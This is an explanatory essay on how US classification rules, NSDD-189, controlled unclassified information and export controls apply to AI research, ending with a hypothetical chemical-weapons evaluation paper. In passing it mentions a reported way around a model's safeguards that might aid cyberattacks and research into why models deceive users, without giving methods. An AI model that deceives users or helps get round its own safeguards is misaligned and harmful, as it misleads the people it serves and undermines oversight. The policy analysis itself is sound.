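# Drawing the line between classified work and open fundamental research in AI

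## What does it mean to classify research, and what in an AI project could be classified?

Classification is the United States government's procedure for making information secret to protect national security. An authorised official judges that disclosure would harm the country and assigns the information one of three levels. After that, only people whom the government has cleared and who need the information for their work may see it. In fundamental research, by contrast, scientists customarily publish their basic and applied results, and others check them and build on them.

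Artificial intelligence brings the two customs into conflict. Government agencies fund AI research, test AI systems and buy them for military and intelligence work, and the kinds of result published in conference papers can also help a rival state. The conflict would be sharpest in a government AI project, in which a state develops the most capable AI itself or directs the companies that do. Such a project is so far only a proposal. A 1985 presidential directive, NSDD-189, leaves federally funded fundamental research unrestricted unless someone classifies it. How much protection that gives depends on what officials may classify.

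### Executive Order 13526

Presidents created the classification system with little help from Congress. Franklin D. Roosevelt issued the first classification directive in March 1940, citing a 1938 statute on the security of military installations and equipment. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Security Classification Policy and Procedure*, nothing in the statute's legislative history indicated that Congress anticipated such a system. A 1951 order extended the power to classify to agencies outside the military.

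The current rules come from Executive Order 13526, which Barack Obama signed in December 2009 to replace a 1995 order. The text is on the Obama White House's *21st Century Government* page. The order was still in force in August 2026, when the director of the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which supervises the classification system, named it as the source of the rules in ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026). The rules could change. The Public Interest Declassification Board, an advisory body, spent part of 2025 evaluating structural reform, and because the rules are a presidential order, a president could change which AI research is classified without a vote in Congress.

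An official may classify information under the order only if four conditions hold. The official must have the authority to classify. The government must own or control the information, or have produced or commissioned it. The information must fall under at least one of eight listed categories. Finally, the official must reasonably expect unauthorised disclosure to damage national security, and be able to identify or describe that damage.

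The classification level depends on the damage expected from disclosure, which is "damage" for Confidential information, "serious damage" for Secret, and "exceptionally grave damage" for Top Secret. The definitions don't explain how to tell these degrees of damage apart, so the official must use judgement. If there is significant doubt, the official should choose the lower level or not classify at all. The official also sets an end date. If the official can't identify an earlier date, the default is ten years, which is longer than large language models have been sold commercially. The period can be extended to as much as twenty-five years, with exceptions for human intelligence sources and the key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction.

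Two of the eight categories apply directly to AI. One covers "scientific, technological, or economic matters relating to the national security". The other covers the vulnerabilities and capabilities of systems, installations, infrastructures, projects and plans that relate to national security. The second category is broad enough to cover a language model's ability to break into computer networks, a weakness in the filter meant to stop it from doing so, and the data centre that houses the model. Depending on how a model is used, it may also fall under the categories for weapons systems, intelligence methods and cryptology, or the development of weapons of mass destruction.

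Only certain officials may make an original classification, the first decision that something is secret. Under the White House order, they are the president, the vice president, agency heads, officials whom the president designates, and others who hold a written delegation. They must take training every year, including on how to avoid classifying too much, or lose the authority until they do. In an August 2026 notice described in ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*, the Air Force said that hundreds of officials hold the authority, rely on outdated programs, make many errors and frequently overclassify. The Air Force was inviting industry to propose a replacement system, so it had some reason to describe the present one unfavorably. But Steve Feinberg, the Deputy Secretary of War, made much the same complaint in October when he ordered a trial of AI tools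 for classification.

People who apply an existing decision need no such authority. If an authorised official decides that the results of a certain cyber evaluation are Secret, an engineer who later quotes one of those results in a progress report must mark the passage Secret too. This is derivative classification, and staff usually work from a classification guide, which lists what is classified in their programme. Derivative classification also covers paraphrasing and "generating in new form" information that is already classified. The last phrase is hard to apply when a laboratory trains a model on classified documents. The model may be able to reproduce parts of them in other words, but the order's definition doesn't specify whether the weights themselves count as a new form of the documents.

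A researcher on a government grant or contract can also find something that seems to need secrecy but that no official has considered yet. The researcher must then protect the finding and send it to the responsible agency, which has thirty days to decide whether to classify it.

### Two limits on the power to classify

The ownership condition keeps a good deal of AI work out of reach. A company that trains a model with its own money, for its own purposes, has produced nothing for the government. The government neither owns nor controls the result, and no official can classify it under this order. The position changes when the company works under a government contract, because it then produces the results for the government. (Nuclear weapons information is a case apart: the Atomic Energy Act makes it Restricted Data, secret whoever produces it, and the order leaves that statute untouched.)

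Mixed cases are harder. When an agency tests a company's model, the agency's report is government information, but the model still belongs to the company. If a company adapts its commercial model for a secret military network, the adapted version, unlike the original, looks like something made for the government. Agencies may already face this question, since ExecutiveGov reports that the Department of War signed agreements with eight companies in May 2026 to deploy AI on its classified networks. The order's list of definitions also has no entry for "control", which would matter if a state directed AI companies without buying their work.

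The other limit is section 1.7(b) of the White House order, which forbids officials to classify "basic scientific research information not clearly related to the national security". This settles little for university research, because someone must still judge whether the information is basic scientific research and whether it is clearly related to national security.

The order defines 47 terms, but "basic scientific research" is not one of them. In some sciences, turning a discovery into a weapon takes a lot of engineering, so an official can say roughly where the basic research ends. In AI, the same experiment often serves both basic research and its application. For example, a paper on how a model's performance improves with more training data reports a general finding about learning, and a developer can use it the same week to plan a larger model.

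"Clearly related to the national security" is also hard to define precisely. The order defines national security broadly, as the national defence or foreign relations of the United States. In June 2026 Donald Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, that directs the national security agencies to adopt the most advanced AI models from several vendors (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, 2026). Because soldiers and intelligence analysts use such models, an official could connect almost any advance in language modelling to national defence.

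Research with no bearing on national security would fail the damage condition anyway, so the sentence adds protection only through the word "clearly", which means a faint or speculative connection should not be enough to classify research. The sentence is mainly useful to an agency that already wants to publish and needs a rule to cite. It is much less useful to a scientist who disagrees with the agency, because the order creates no right enforceable against the government in court.

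A scientist who has authorised access to the information can instead challenge its classification internally and then appeal to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel. In August 2026, ISOO put the panel's docket at more than 1,200 appeals, over half of them there because an agency had missed its deadline. Many of these appeals may not concern research, since the panel also hears requests from the public for the release of old records. Still, with a queue that long, an appeal would be little help in a research field that moves in months, though ISOO issued new procedures the same month that are meant to shorten the queue.

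### The parts of an AI project

Officials classify items of information and not whole programmes. Under the order, an agency must mark which portions of a document are secret and which are not. Where a document is mostly open, its writers should if practicable move the secret portion into a separate addendum so that the rest can circulate. A government could therefore treat an AI project the same way and decide part by part. The parts are these:

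- Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever has a copy can run and modify the model without repeating the training.
- Training methods are the algorithms, recipes and engineering knowledge that turn data and computing power into a model.
- Training data are the text, code, images and recorded judgements from which the model learns.
- Computing plans set out how many chips the project has, where they stand, how much power they draw and when the next large training run begins.
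- Security measures are the physical, computer and personnel protections that guard the project against theft and sabotage.
- Evaluations are tests of what a model can do or tends to do, including things that its developers hope it cannot do.
- Safety research looks for ways to make AI systems do what people intend, and to detect when they do not.

Nearly all of this fits one of the order's categories, provided the government owns or controls it. Weights and training methods are technological matters. Computing plans and security measures concern the vulnerabilities and capabilities of installations, and evaluations concern the capabilities of systems. Whether to classify evaluations is already a practical question. Mullick (2026), in *Trump order sets AI security benchmarks*, reported that a June 2026 order created classified benchmarks for advanced models.

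Safety research is hard to categorize. A study of why a model deceives its users contributes to science, but it may also describe a weakness that an adversary could exploit in a model an army relies on. In that case, it clearly falls under "vulnerabilities".

If the categories cover almost everything, the decision to classify depends on the damage condition. An official must be able to describe the harm that would follow if outsiders learned each part of the project, and that harm will differ from part to part. For example, someone who steals a file of weights has a working model, while someone who reads a paper explaining why models fail would still need a model, a target and a good deal of skill to do any harm with it.

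### State secrecy and company secrecy

Much of what outsiders cannot learn about the leading AI models is unclassified information that companies withhold, often to protect a lead over their competitors. To outsiders, this secrecy looks like classification because no paper appears in either case, but the two work differently.

A company can keep its training recipe secret without giving a reason and can publish it at any time. A government official can classify the same recipe only if the government has legal control over it, and must cite a category, choose a level and set an end date. A leak does not automatically lift the classification. Under the White House order, officials may not classify information to hide violations of law, prevent embarrassment or "restrain competition", and those who knowingly classify in breach of the order face sanctions. So an official may not classify a recipe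 to preserve one American company's lead over another, but may classify it if the government controls it and the official can describe the damage that disclosure to a foreign military would cause.

In a government AI project that relied on companies, both government classification and commercial secrecy would apply. An agency might decide that a piece of safety research need not be classified, but the contractor might still refuse to release it because it reveals something about a commercial product.

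As of early December 2026, companies build the most capable AI models and the government is their customer. Nguyen, the first chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency, describes the United States in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* as a leading buyer of a technology that it "did not design, cannot replicate, and cannot easily walk away from". In October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force ("super intelligence" is his preferred term for AI) under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. The Force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on the government's role, and it will not be a research laboratory, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* (2026). A few days before the Force was created, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic had signed a White House accord on internal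 controls, outside audits and board oversight. *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary and without legally binding rules. On 3 December the companies agreed with officials to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). None of these deadlines concerns what the companies may publish.

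The existing program closest to a government AI project is the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. It joins 15 federal agencies with industry, universities and the Department of Energy's national laboratories, according to the government page *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*. *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026) puts the agencies' commitments at over $5 billion across 278 projects. The mission's purpose is to speed up scientific research with AI rather than to build the most capable models. But the agencies and their laboratories produce their work for the government, so it meets the ownership condition, which a private company's own work does not. An official who could describe the damage from disclosing that work could classify it.

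## What does NSDD-189 protect, and how firmly?

NSDD-189, which Ronald Reagan signed in September 1985, bars agencies from restricting unclassified fundamental research that they fund, unless a statute provides for the restriction. Executive Order 13526 governs what officials may classify. The policy in NSDD-189 is only one paragraph long, so the protection depends heavily on how people interpret a few phrases.

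### The wording of the directive

The White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985) defines fundamental research as "basic and applied research in science and engineering" whose results "ordinarily are published and shared broadly within the scientific community". The definition excludes proprietary research, as well as industrial development, design, production and product use, whose results companies and agencies ordinarily restrict.

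NSDD-189's definition of fundamental research includes applied work, so a project doesn't lose its protection by having a practical aim. Protection depends on whether scientists ordinarily publish results of that kind, which can change quickly in AI. The definition doesn't specify whose publishing practices count. If the companies that build the largest models stop publishing their training methods, an official could argue that such results are no longer ordinarily published. A university group doing the same work would then have a weaker claim to protection, even if it intended to publish.

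When national security requires control over information from fundamental research, the agency must classify it. The agency may not restrict the "conduct or reporting" of research it has not classified. A programme manager worried by a draft paper therefore has to persuade an official with classification authority to act, and that official has to be able to describe the harm. Without the directive, the manager could write a veto into the grant and never explain the danger to anyone. The word "conduct" also seems to cover who works on a project, which matters for the recent disputes over foreign collaborators.

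Agencies must decide whether to classify research before they award a grant or contract, so a university knows the terms in advance and can decline. They must also review their awards periodically, so a decision to leave a project open isn't final. In AI the early decision will often be a guess. A team studying how a model stores facts may discover an inexpensive way to remove the model's safety training, which no one could have foreseen from the proposal.

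The last phrase of the directive allows restrictions "as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes". In *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted*, a November 1985 column in AIP's *Physics Today*, IBM's chief scientist, Lewis Branscomb, welcomed the directive as a milestone but warned that this exception "bears watching". He had in mind the export control laws, which require a licence to send certain technical knowledge abroad or share it with foreign nationals, even if it is unclassified.

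*Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, a 1986 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, called the exception a loophole. A cover memorandum sent to Cabinet officers with the directive emphasised that agencies kept their power to control unclassified information wherever Congress had expressly granted it, and didn't mention any need for caution in using that power. Some exception was unavoidable, since a president can't suspend a statute by directive, but the critics were right about its effect. Agencies could no longer invent their own restrictions, but they could still apply any that Congress had authorised or might authorise later.

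### The Corson panel

The export laws worried scientists because officials had recently begun to apply them to universities. Under Jimmy Carter and then Reagan, officials began to suspect that open science was helping the Soviet military. The National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982) lists what followed. Officials told university researchers working on microelectronics under Pentagon contracts that export rules covered their results. They insisted that scientists withdraw papers from international meetings at short notice, refused some foreign visits, and asked universities to help monitor foreign students. They also considered removing the exemption for basic research from the executive order on classification. In cryptography, the National Security Agency had arranged voluntary review of manuscripts before publication.

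The Department of Defense and the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much university science, sponsored the study to assess whether such controls made sense. Dale Corson, a physicist and former president of Cornell University, chaired the panel. It heard from the Central Intelligence Agency, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the FBI as well as universities and companies, so it didn't rely only on people with an interest in openness.

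The panel found that the Soviet Union had acquired a great deal of American technology, much of it relevant to weapons, but that very little had come through universities and open scientific communication. It also doubted that Soviet forces could gain much direct military benefit from published science in the near term. Controls would slow American research, hamper the training of new scientists and make it harder for results to reach American industry and the armed forces. The panel therefore preferred staying ahead ("security by accomplishment") to hiding what the country knew ("security by secrecy").

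The panel did not want everything open. It sorted university research into a large open area, some work that clearly needed classification, and a small grey area in between. Under its recommendations, the government should leave research unrestricted unless the technology met all four of these conditions:

- The technology is developing rapidly, and little time passes between the basic science and its application.
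- It has identifiable direct military uses, or it has both civil and military uses and the research concerns techniques for producing it.
- Its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term.
- The United States is the only source, or any friendly country that could supply it has equally secure controls.

Much AI research would meet the first condition. Work on training methods would probably also meet the second, since it concerns how to produce a technology with both civil and military uses. The third requires a judgement about a particular rival and result. The fourth is the hardest to meet, because it fails as soon as a laboratory in a country without comparable controls publishes the same method.

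If research met all four conditions but didn't warrant classification, the panel would have allowed two restrictions, both by written agreement. The government could exclude nationals of designated countries from the project, though not from the campus or the classroom. It could also require researchers to send certain manuscripts to the agency when they sent them to the publisher. The agency would have 60 days to ask for changes, and the university would keep the right to publish. According to the National Academies' compiled recommendations, the government should also keep a record of every such restriction and should not use export rules for the grey area.

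Reagan's directive cites the panel's finding about universities but leaves out the grey area. Except where statutes provide otherwise, an agency can only classify fundamental research or leave it alone. This is simpler than the panel's scheme and, for most research, more protective. But in borderline cases, an agency that would have been satisfied with 60 days to discuss a paper may classify it instead, because the directive offers no milder step.

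### Legal force and reaffirmations

NSDD-189 is a president's instruction to the agencies under him. It binds them until a president withdraws or replaces it, which he can do without consulting Congress, or until Congress overrides it by passing a law. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Fundamental Research, National Security, and the Quiet Shift Facing Universities* (2026) describes it as "still-current". The text sets out "the policy of this Administration" and gives researchers no means of enforcing it. A professor whose grant officer demands a veto over papers can cite the directive in the negotiation, but could not count on winning a lawsuit with it. The protection is firmer where an agency has put the same principle into a regulation, as the Commerce Department has in its export rules.

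Because the directive depends on officials choosing to follow it, later administrations have had to confirm it. In November 2001, weeks after the September 11 attacks, national security adviser Condoleezza Rice wrote that the directive would remain in effect while the administration reviewed its export controls. *Balancing Scientific Publication and National Security Concerns* (Shea, 2003), a report to Congress, still described classification as the federal policy for limiting the spread of fundamental research.

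Practice was still drifting away from the policy. FAS's *DoD Renounces Security Restrictions on Unclassified Research* (2008) quotes Jacques Gansler, a former under secretary of defense, and Alice Gast, a former vice president of MIT, who led a study of science and security after the attacks. They described new limits on publishing and on who could take part in research, and a growing number of projects that agencies labelled "sensitive but unclassified". That label was the kind of control NSDD-189 rules out. In June 2008 John Young, the under secretary responsible for Pentagon research, ordered defence agencies not to restrict the results of unclassified fundamental research.

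His successor Ashton Carter issued almost the same memorandum in May 2010. In *DoD Affirms Policy on Open Research*, Aftergood (2010) reports that he could not find out what prompted it. Carter wrote that "additional clarifying guidance" was necessary, which suggests that some programme managers had carried on as before.

The two memoranda strengthened the policy by directing managers not to run fundamental research in a way that would lead to limits on publication or on foreign researchers. Carter added that managers should not structure awards so that export controls applied. But the memoranda also weakened the policy by widening its exceptions. The directive makes an exception only for statutes, and Young and Carter added regulations and executive orders. The executive branch can issue both without Congress, so it gave itself more room to depart from its own rule.

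### Four AI projects

The clearest case for protection is a university group with a federal grant to study interpretability, or how a model's internal computations produce its answers. The government pays for the work, which is basic or applied science that researchers ordinarily publish. Unless the agency classifies the project, it may restrict the papers only if a statute allows it. The group can give up this protection, for example by letting a company approve every paper in exchange for access to an unreleased model. The results then look proprietary, and Mayer Brown explains that the export rules don't treat research as fundamental if the researchers have accepted such restrictions.

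A model trained at a national laboratory is harder to place. The directive names laboratories alongside colleges and universities, and Branscomb, in his AIP column, took it to cover unclassified, open work at the national laboratories. Staff who compare training methods and write up the results are therefore doing fundamental research. It is less certain that the model's weights are protected. They may literally be a product of research, but building a working system also resembles the development and production that the definition excludes. The laboratory's purpose in building the model probably determines whether the weights are protected. A model of protein structures that the laboratory means to release to other scientists has a good claim to protection, while an internal tool for weapons designers has almost none, even before anyone classifies it.

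A company working under a defence contract will usually fall outside the definition. If the Pentagon pays it to adapt a commercial model for a military network, the work is design and production, and the contract can limit what the company publishes. But Branscomb thought the directive also covered fundamental research in corporate laboratories, and the memoranda of 2008 and 2010 protect "contracted fundamental research". A contract to study why models give false answers, with publication planned from the start, could qualify. A single contract may well include both kinds of work, and a company that wanted to publish the open part would have to separate them before signing.

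NSDD-189 covers only federally funded research, so it doesn't protect research that a company funds itself. The executive order on classification doesn't reach such research either, so the company doesn't need protection from that order. But its scientists can't invoke the directive against export controls or against an employer that prefers to keep their findings private. Since companies build the most capable models, much of the research on those models falls outside the directive. If a government AI project took over the funding, the company's safety research might meet the directive's definition of fundamental research, but most of its model-building would still be excluded because it counts as development.

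### Limits on collaborators since 2025

The new rules of 2025 and 2026 mostly restrict whom American scientists may work with. They grew out of a presidential memorandum of January 2021, NSPM-33, under which agencies collect more information about researchers' foreign ties. Congress went further in the defence act for fiscal year 2025. According to a legal summary on Mondaq (2026), the Pentagon may not fund a university "for the specific purposes of conducting fundamental research in collaboration with" an academic institution on its Section 1286 list, or with that institution's employees. The following year's act extended the ban, though an assistant secretary can waive it case by case in the interest of national security. The July 2026 version of the list names 130 institutions, including prominent civilian universities. Most are Chinese, and the rest are Russian or Iranian.

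These acts use the exception that the *Bulletin* article called a loophole in 1986. The ban limits the conduct of unclassified fundamental research. NSDD-189 would otherwise forbid such a limit, but Congress enacted this one by statute, so the Pentagon can enforce it without breaching the directive.

The NSF's position is less clear. In a letter of 8 July 2026, it announced that from fiscal year 2027 it would stop funding research in collaboration with organisations on a range of government lists. The law firm Steptoe, writing on Mondaq (2026), notes that senior researchers would also have to give up any position with a listed organisation, or research support from one. Science's *New NSF policy would ban almost all collaborations with Chinese scientists* (2026) reported that the NSF was abandoning its attempt to weigh the risks of each collaboration against its benefits. Mervis (2026), in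 *New NSF Policy Would Ban Most Collaborations With Chinese Scientists*, recalled that only two years earlier the agency's head of research security had warned against being "fixated on achieving zero risk".

The NSF announced the ban as its own policy, so whether the ban fits the directive depends partly on its statutory authority. The agency could also argue that the ban restricts nobody, since scientists can still pursue a collaboration with other money. That argument works for joint projects but less well for the rule on outside positions and support, which extends beyond the research the NSF funds.

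The Pentagon meanwhile began to enforce its own rules. On 17 August it ordered 30 universities to audit their foreign partnerships, end the problematic ones and report by the end of the month, or risk losing research funding. An unnamed official said Harvard, MIT and Johns Hopkins were among them (Hollingsworth, 2026, *Pentagon pushes ‘zero tolerance' audit on foreign university partnerships*). In October the Pentagon announced that all 30 had dealt with the relationships they had identified. The audits led to more than 80 actions to end such ties, including precautionary ones with partners that were not on the list (Military Times, 2026, *Academic institutions sever foreign research ties to comply with Pentagon order*).

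Supporters of the limits point to how common these partnerships had become. AMAC's *Pentagon Orders Universities to Cut Ties With Chinese Military*, an article from a conservative advocacy group, reports that a 2025 congressional investigation found roughly 1,400 papers over two years that acknowledged Pentagon funding and involved Chinese organisations. More than half involved organisations tied to China's defence research and industry. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, argued in a statement on the audits that universities that repeatedly ignore such ties should face consequences for misusing public money (House Select Committee on China, *Moolenaar*, 2026).

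The number of papers doesn't by itself show a loss, because anyone in China can read a published paper, whoever wrote it. The stronger argument is that a partner gains knowledge by doing the work. The Corson panel singled out the "know-how" that people gain from long participation in a project, and it was willing to exclude some foreign nationals for that reason. In AI, someone who spends a year with a research group learns which experiments failed and how the group keeps a large training run stable, and little of that appears in the paper. The panel's reassuring view of China is also out of date. In 1982 it noted that American policy was to help China modernise its industry, and that China had limited capacity to turn the technology to military use.

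Even so, the new rules are much broader than the panel's proposal. The panel would have excluded foreign nationals only from research that met all four of its conditions. The current bans depend on the partner's employer, so they apply equally to a joint paper on pure mathematics and one on missile guidance.

Universities object mainly to this breadth, and to the suggestion that they have been careless. Sarah Spreitzer of the American Council on Education, which represents university presidents, told Hollingsworth that the Pentagon had implied wrongdoing without evidence. She said that her council had helped develop the first version of the list, and that most of its members had since moved away from research with the listed institutions. She also feared that the government would hold universities responsible for partnerships older than the list. Tobin Smith of the Association of American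 Universities accepts that agencies should assess the risk of each collaboration, but he worries that they are moving to a "blanket mode" in which "who you publish with" matters more than what the science is (Brainard, 2026, *US Researchers Face New Limits On Publishing With Foreign Collaborators*).

Limiting who may collaborate on research leaves the results open in principle. An American group with an NSF grant for interpretability could publish everything it found, and a listed university in China could read it the same day, though the two could not write the paper together. White House policy keeps to this distinction between restricting collaboration and restricting publication. The *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026), released in August, states that American research "remains open and is more secure" as a result of NSPM-33. It proposes to bar high-risk entities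 from fundamental research funding, vet proposals automatically and monitor funded projects, but none of its seven research-security measures would limit what scientists may publish. It also calls for agencies to roll back over-classification that keeps qualified people out of national security work.

In practice the distinction is less clear. The NSF's letter does not define "collaboration", and Steptoe advises universities on Mondaq that the term may include joint publications. Since at least 2003, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, has required scientists to get its approval before publishing work with a significant foreign component. A *Science* report excerpted by the UCLA Faculty Association (2026) quotes a university representative who says that NIH managers now appear to count any co-author at a foreign institution as such a component,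 even when all the work took place in the United States. That would affect a large share of papers, since, according to Brainard, 30% of those with NIH funding in 2017 had both American and foreign authors.

A rule that the Office of Management and Budget proposed in 2026 would restrict international collaboration on federal grants and stop researchers from using grant money for publishing costs. AIP's *The Week of July 13, 2026* (2026) reported these terms and said the proposal had drawn nearly 300,000 comments by mid-July. Scientists could still publish, but someone else would have to pay those costs. According to AIP, the advocacy group Stand Up for Science also argued that a grant with such restrictions on collaboration would no longer count as fundamental research under the export rules, so the government could require a licence before researchers shared unclassified results with a foreign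 colleague.

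## What restricts research that is not classified?

In practice, the government can restrict research that is not classified, even though under NSDD-189 an agency can either classify the fundamental research it funds or let the researchers publish. Agencies can protect unclassified information when a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits it. This is called controlled unclassified information (CUI). The government can also apply export controls to unclassified technical knowledge. Whether these rules affect a university project often depends on a clause in its contract.

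### Controlled unclassified information

Barack Obama set up the Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI) system in November 2010 with Executive Order 13556. Until then, agencies used their own labels for sensitive information, including the "sensitive but unclassified" label that Gansler and Gast had criticised. The order put the National Archives in charge of a single system. A 2016 regulation, 32 CFR Part 2002, sets the rules for marking, sharing and releasing CUI. A public registry lists the categories, each with the law, regulation or policy that supports it, and agencies may not create their own categories.

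The system covers information that the government creates or holds, and information that others create or hold on its behalf. A university's or company's own data stay outside it until the work is for the government. An AI project with defence funding could fall under several categories:

- Controlled technical information has a military or space use, and the Pentagon restricts its distribution. Test results for a model that the Pentagon is adapting to plan air operations would probably qualify.
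- Export-controlled information is technical knowledge that needs a licence before it goes to certain countries or people.
- Information on the vulnerabilities of computer systems could include an account of how to get past a deployed model's safeguards.
- Proprietary business information could include what a company tells an agency about an unreleased model.

Controlled technical information is likely to be the category that matters most in AI. Its limits are hard to determine because once soldiers use language models, a cheaper way to train one has a military use. The category excludes information that is already lawfully public, but that exclusion doesn't cover a new result that a team hasn't yet published.

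People need a lawful government purpose to see controlled unclassified information (CUI), but not a security clearance, and an agency can add a marking that excludes foreign nationals. Defence contractors must keep the information on computer systems that meet NIST SP 800-171, a standard from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The revision the Pentagon uses has 110 requirements, and National Law Review's *CMMC Phase 2* lists access control, incident response and system monitoring among their subjects. A university may also need physical security plans that it monitors centrally, according to the National Academies' *Confucius Institutes at U.S. Institutions of Higher Education* (2023). An AI group that trains its models on a cluster open to the whole campus would probably have to buy or rent separate machines.

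The Pentagon checks compliance through the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). Level 2 is the basic level for contractors that handle CUI. In Phase 1, which began on 10 November 2025, contractors mostly assess themselves. Phase 2 would have brought in outside assessors a year later, but the Pentagon suspended it in July 2026 for a 60-day review. MeriTalk's *DOD Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements* quotes the official reason, that compliance "is forcing innovative companies out" of defence work. The suspension was still in effect in early October. While it lasts, programme managers may require only self-assessments, according to the National Law Review.

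The duty to protect the information hasn't changed. Mondaq's *Department Of War Immediately Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements* warns that the Justice Department still uses the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government, to investigate contractors it suspects of breaking the security rules. A university that accepts CUI under these terms therefore assesses its own security and takes a legal risk if it overstates it. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* reports that most contractors surveyed by the assessment firm Redspin already had Level 2 certification or were still working towards it.

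### Contract clauses and fundamental research

A standard Pentagon contract clause, DFARS 252.204-7000, forbids a contractor to release unclassified information about its project without the contracting officer's written approval. The 2016 version exempts fundamental research on two conditions. The officer must determine in writing that the project is fundamental research as NSDD-189 defines it, and the project must involve no "covered defense information", a term that includes CUI. A university that wants to publish freely therefore has to request this determination before it signs the contract. If it signs without one, it needs permission for each paper, even if everyone in the field would call the work basic research.

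The second condition creates a problem for NSDD-189, because the Pentagon doesn't count a project as fundamental research if it includes CUI. A programme manager can thus change a whole project's status by adding one controlled data set, without asking for anything to be classified. The directive's exception also covers only restrictions provided for by statute, whereas a CUI category may rest on a regulation or a government-wide policy.

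The National Academies concluded that controlled unclassified information (CUI) "has blurred the lines for fundamental research" and that its broad categories had created new challenges. They cited a 2019 report in which JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government, urged the National Science Foundation to discourage the use of CUI to put "intermediate-level boundaries" around areas of fundamental research. The National Academies stated their conclusion in an appendix and gave no count of the projects affected, so it is better evidence of a flaw in the rules than of how much research the flaw has stopped.

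### Export controls

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the export rules for technology with both civil and military uses. Under these rules, explaining a controlled technique to a foreign student in Boston can count as an export to the student's country, which lawyers call a "deemed export".

Most university science falls outside the rules because of two exclusions, one for information that is already published and one for technology that arises from fundamental research, provided the researchers intend to publish it. Mayer Brown explains on Mondaq that the research exclusion generally lets scientists collaborate even with nationals of countries of concern.

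Researchers can lose the fundamental research exclusion by accepting restrictions. Stony Brook University's *How is Fundamental Research Defined?* lists prepublication review, a sponsor's approval of publications, and limits on foreign nationals among the conditions that may void it. Even a spoken promise may be enough, so a professor who tells a sponsor by phone that she will wait for its consent before publishing could change the legal position of everyone in her laboratory.

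Whether a team that loses the exclusion needs a licence depends on the technology, the recipient's nationality and institution, and the intended use. The university has to work this out, and do so again when a new student joins. The loss can be temporary. If the sponsor consents and the paper appears, it becomes published information, which anyone may read.

The research exclusion applies to the results of research and doesn't automatically cover the materials used in it. If a company lends a team an unreleased model, the model doesn't become fundamental research just because the team plans to publish its findings.

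### Model weights since January 2025

On 13 January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule. According to Simpson Thacher & Bartlett's *BIS Announces Worldwide Export Controls On Advanced Chips And AI Models* (2025), it was the first American export control on AI models. The rule created a category, 4E091, for the weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ computational operations. Exporters would need a licence to send such weights anywhere except to certain users in a few allied countries, and BIS would normally deny it. The rule also covered weights trained abroad on advanced chips subject to American controls.

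The export controls exempted published weights. They also exempted closed models trained with less computation than the most powerful published model, as Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* explains. The threshold would therefore have risen whenever someone published the weights of a more powerful model. BIS believed that no existing model met the criteria.

The control on model weights, 4E091, never had much effect. In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A new rule formally removed 4E091 on 19 November 2026, along with the provision on foreign-made weights. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists no new control on weights among the new rule's main changes, which concern advanced chips and the data centres that rent computing power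 to Chinese companies. The announcement by BIS (2026) doesn't mention weights either. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and could still revise the new rule.

Between those two decisions, the Commerce Department restricted two AI models without using the weights category. On 12 June 2026 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote to Anthropic that it would need a licence to give any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States, access to its newest models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Officials had heard of a way around Fable's safeguards that might help people carry out cyber attacks. Anthropic responded that the same method worked on models that had been on sale for months (Reddie, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, 2026). Anthropic could not separate foreign from American users at short notice, so it disabled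 both models for everyone.

A second letter on 26 June exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the Mythos requirement. On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, as Miller reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). Fable returned the next day with added safeguards, while Mythos stayed limited to approved American institutions, according to Mondaq's *Choosing Between U.S. And Chinese AI Models*.

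The legal basis for the June letter is doubtful. Lutnick relied on a power to control emerging technologies and on rules about foreign military intelligence. In Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, Mayer Brown points out that BIS advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. A bill before Congress would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS doesn't already have that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued over the letter. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* called the question unsettled.

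At the end of 2026, no export category covers model weights by name, and publishing weights puts them outside the export rules. A developer who keeps weights private and sells access is less certain where it stands, because the Commerce Department could send another letter. Outside researchers who were studying Fable in June lost access to it for nearly three weeks, although their work was unclassified and they had agreed to no restrictions.

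### One paper under three contracts

Suppose a university team wants to know whether a commercial language model could help someone make a chemical weapon. Chemists write 200 questions, put them to the model and grade its answers. The paper will describe the method, report the scores and quote a few answers. The team includes a doctoral student from China and a co-author at a British university.

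Under an unrestricted grant, the project is fundamental research. The student and the British co-author can see everything the team intends to publish, from the first draft, without a licence. The team can publish the paper the day they finish it. The agency could stop publication only by classifying the results or relying on a statute.

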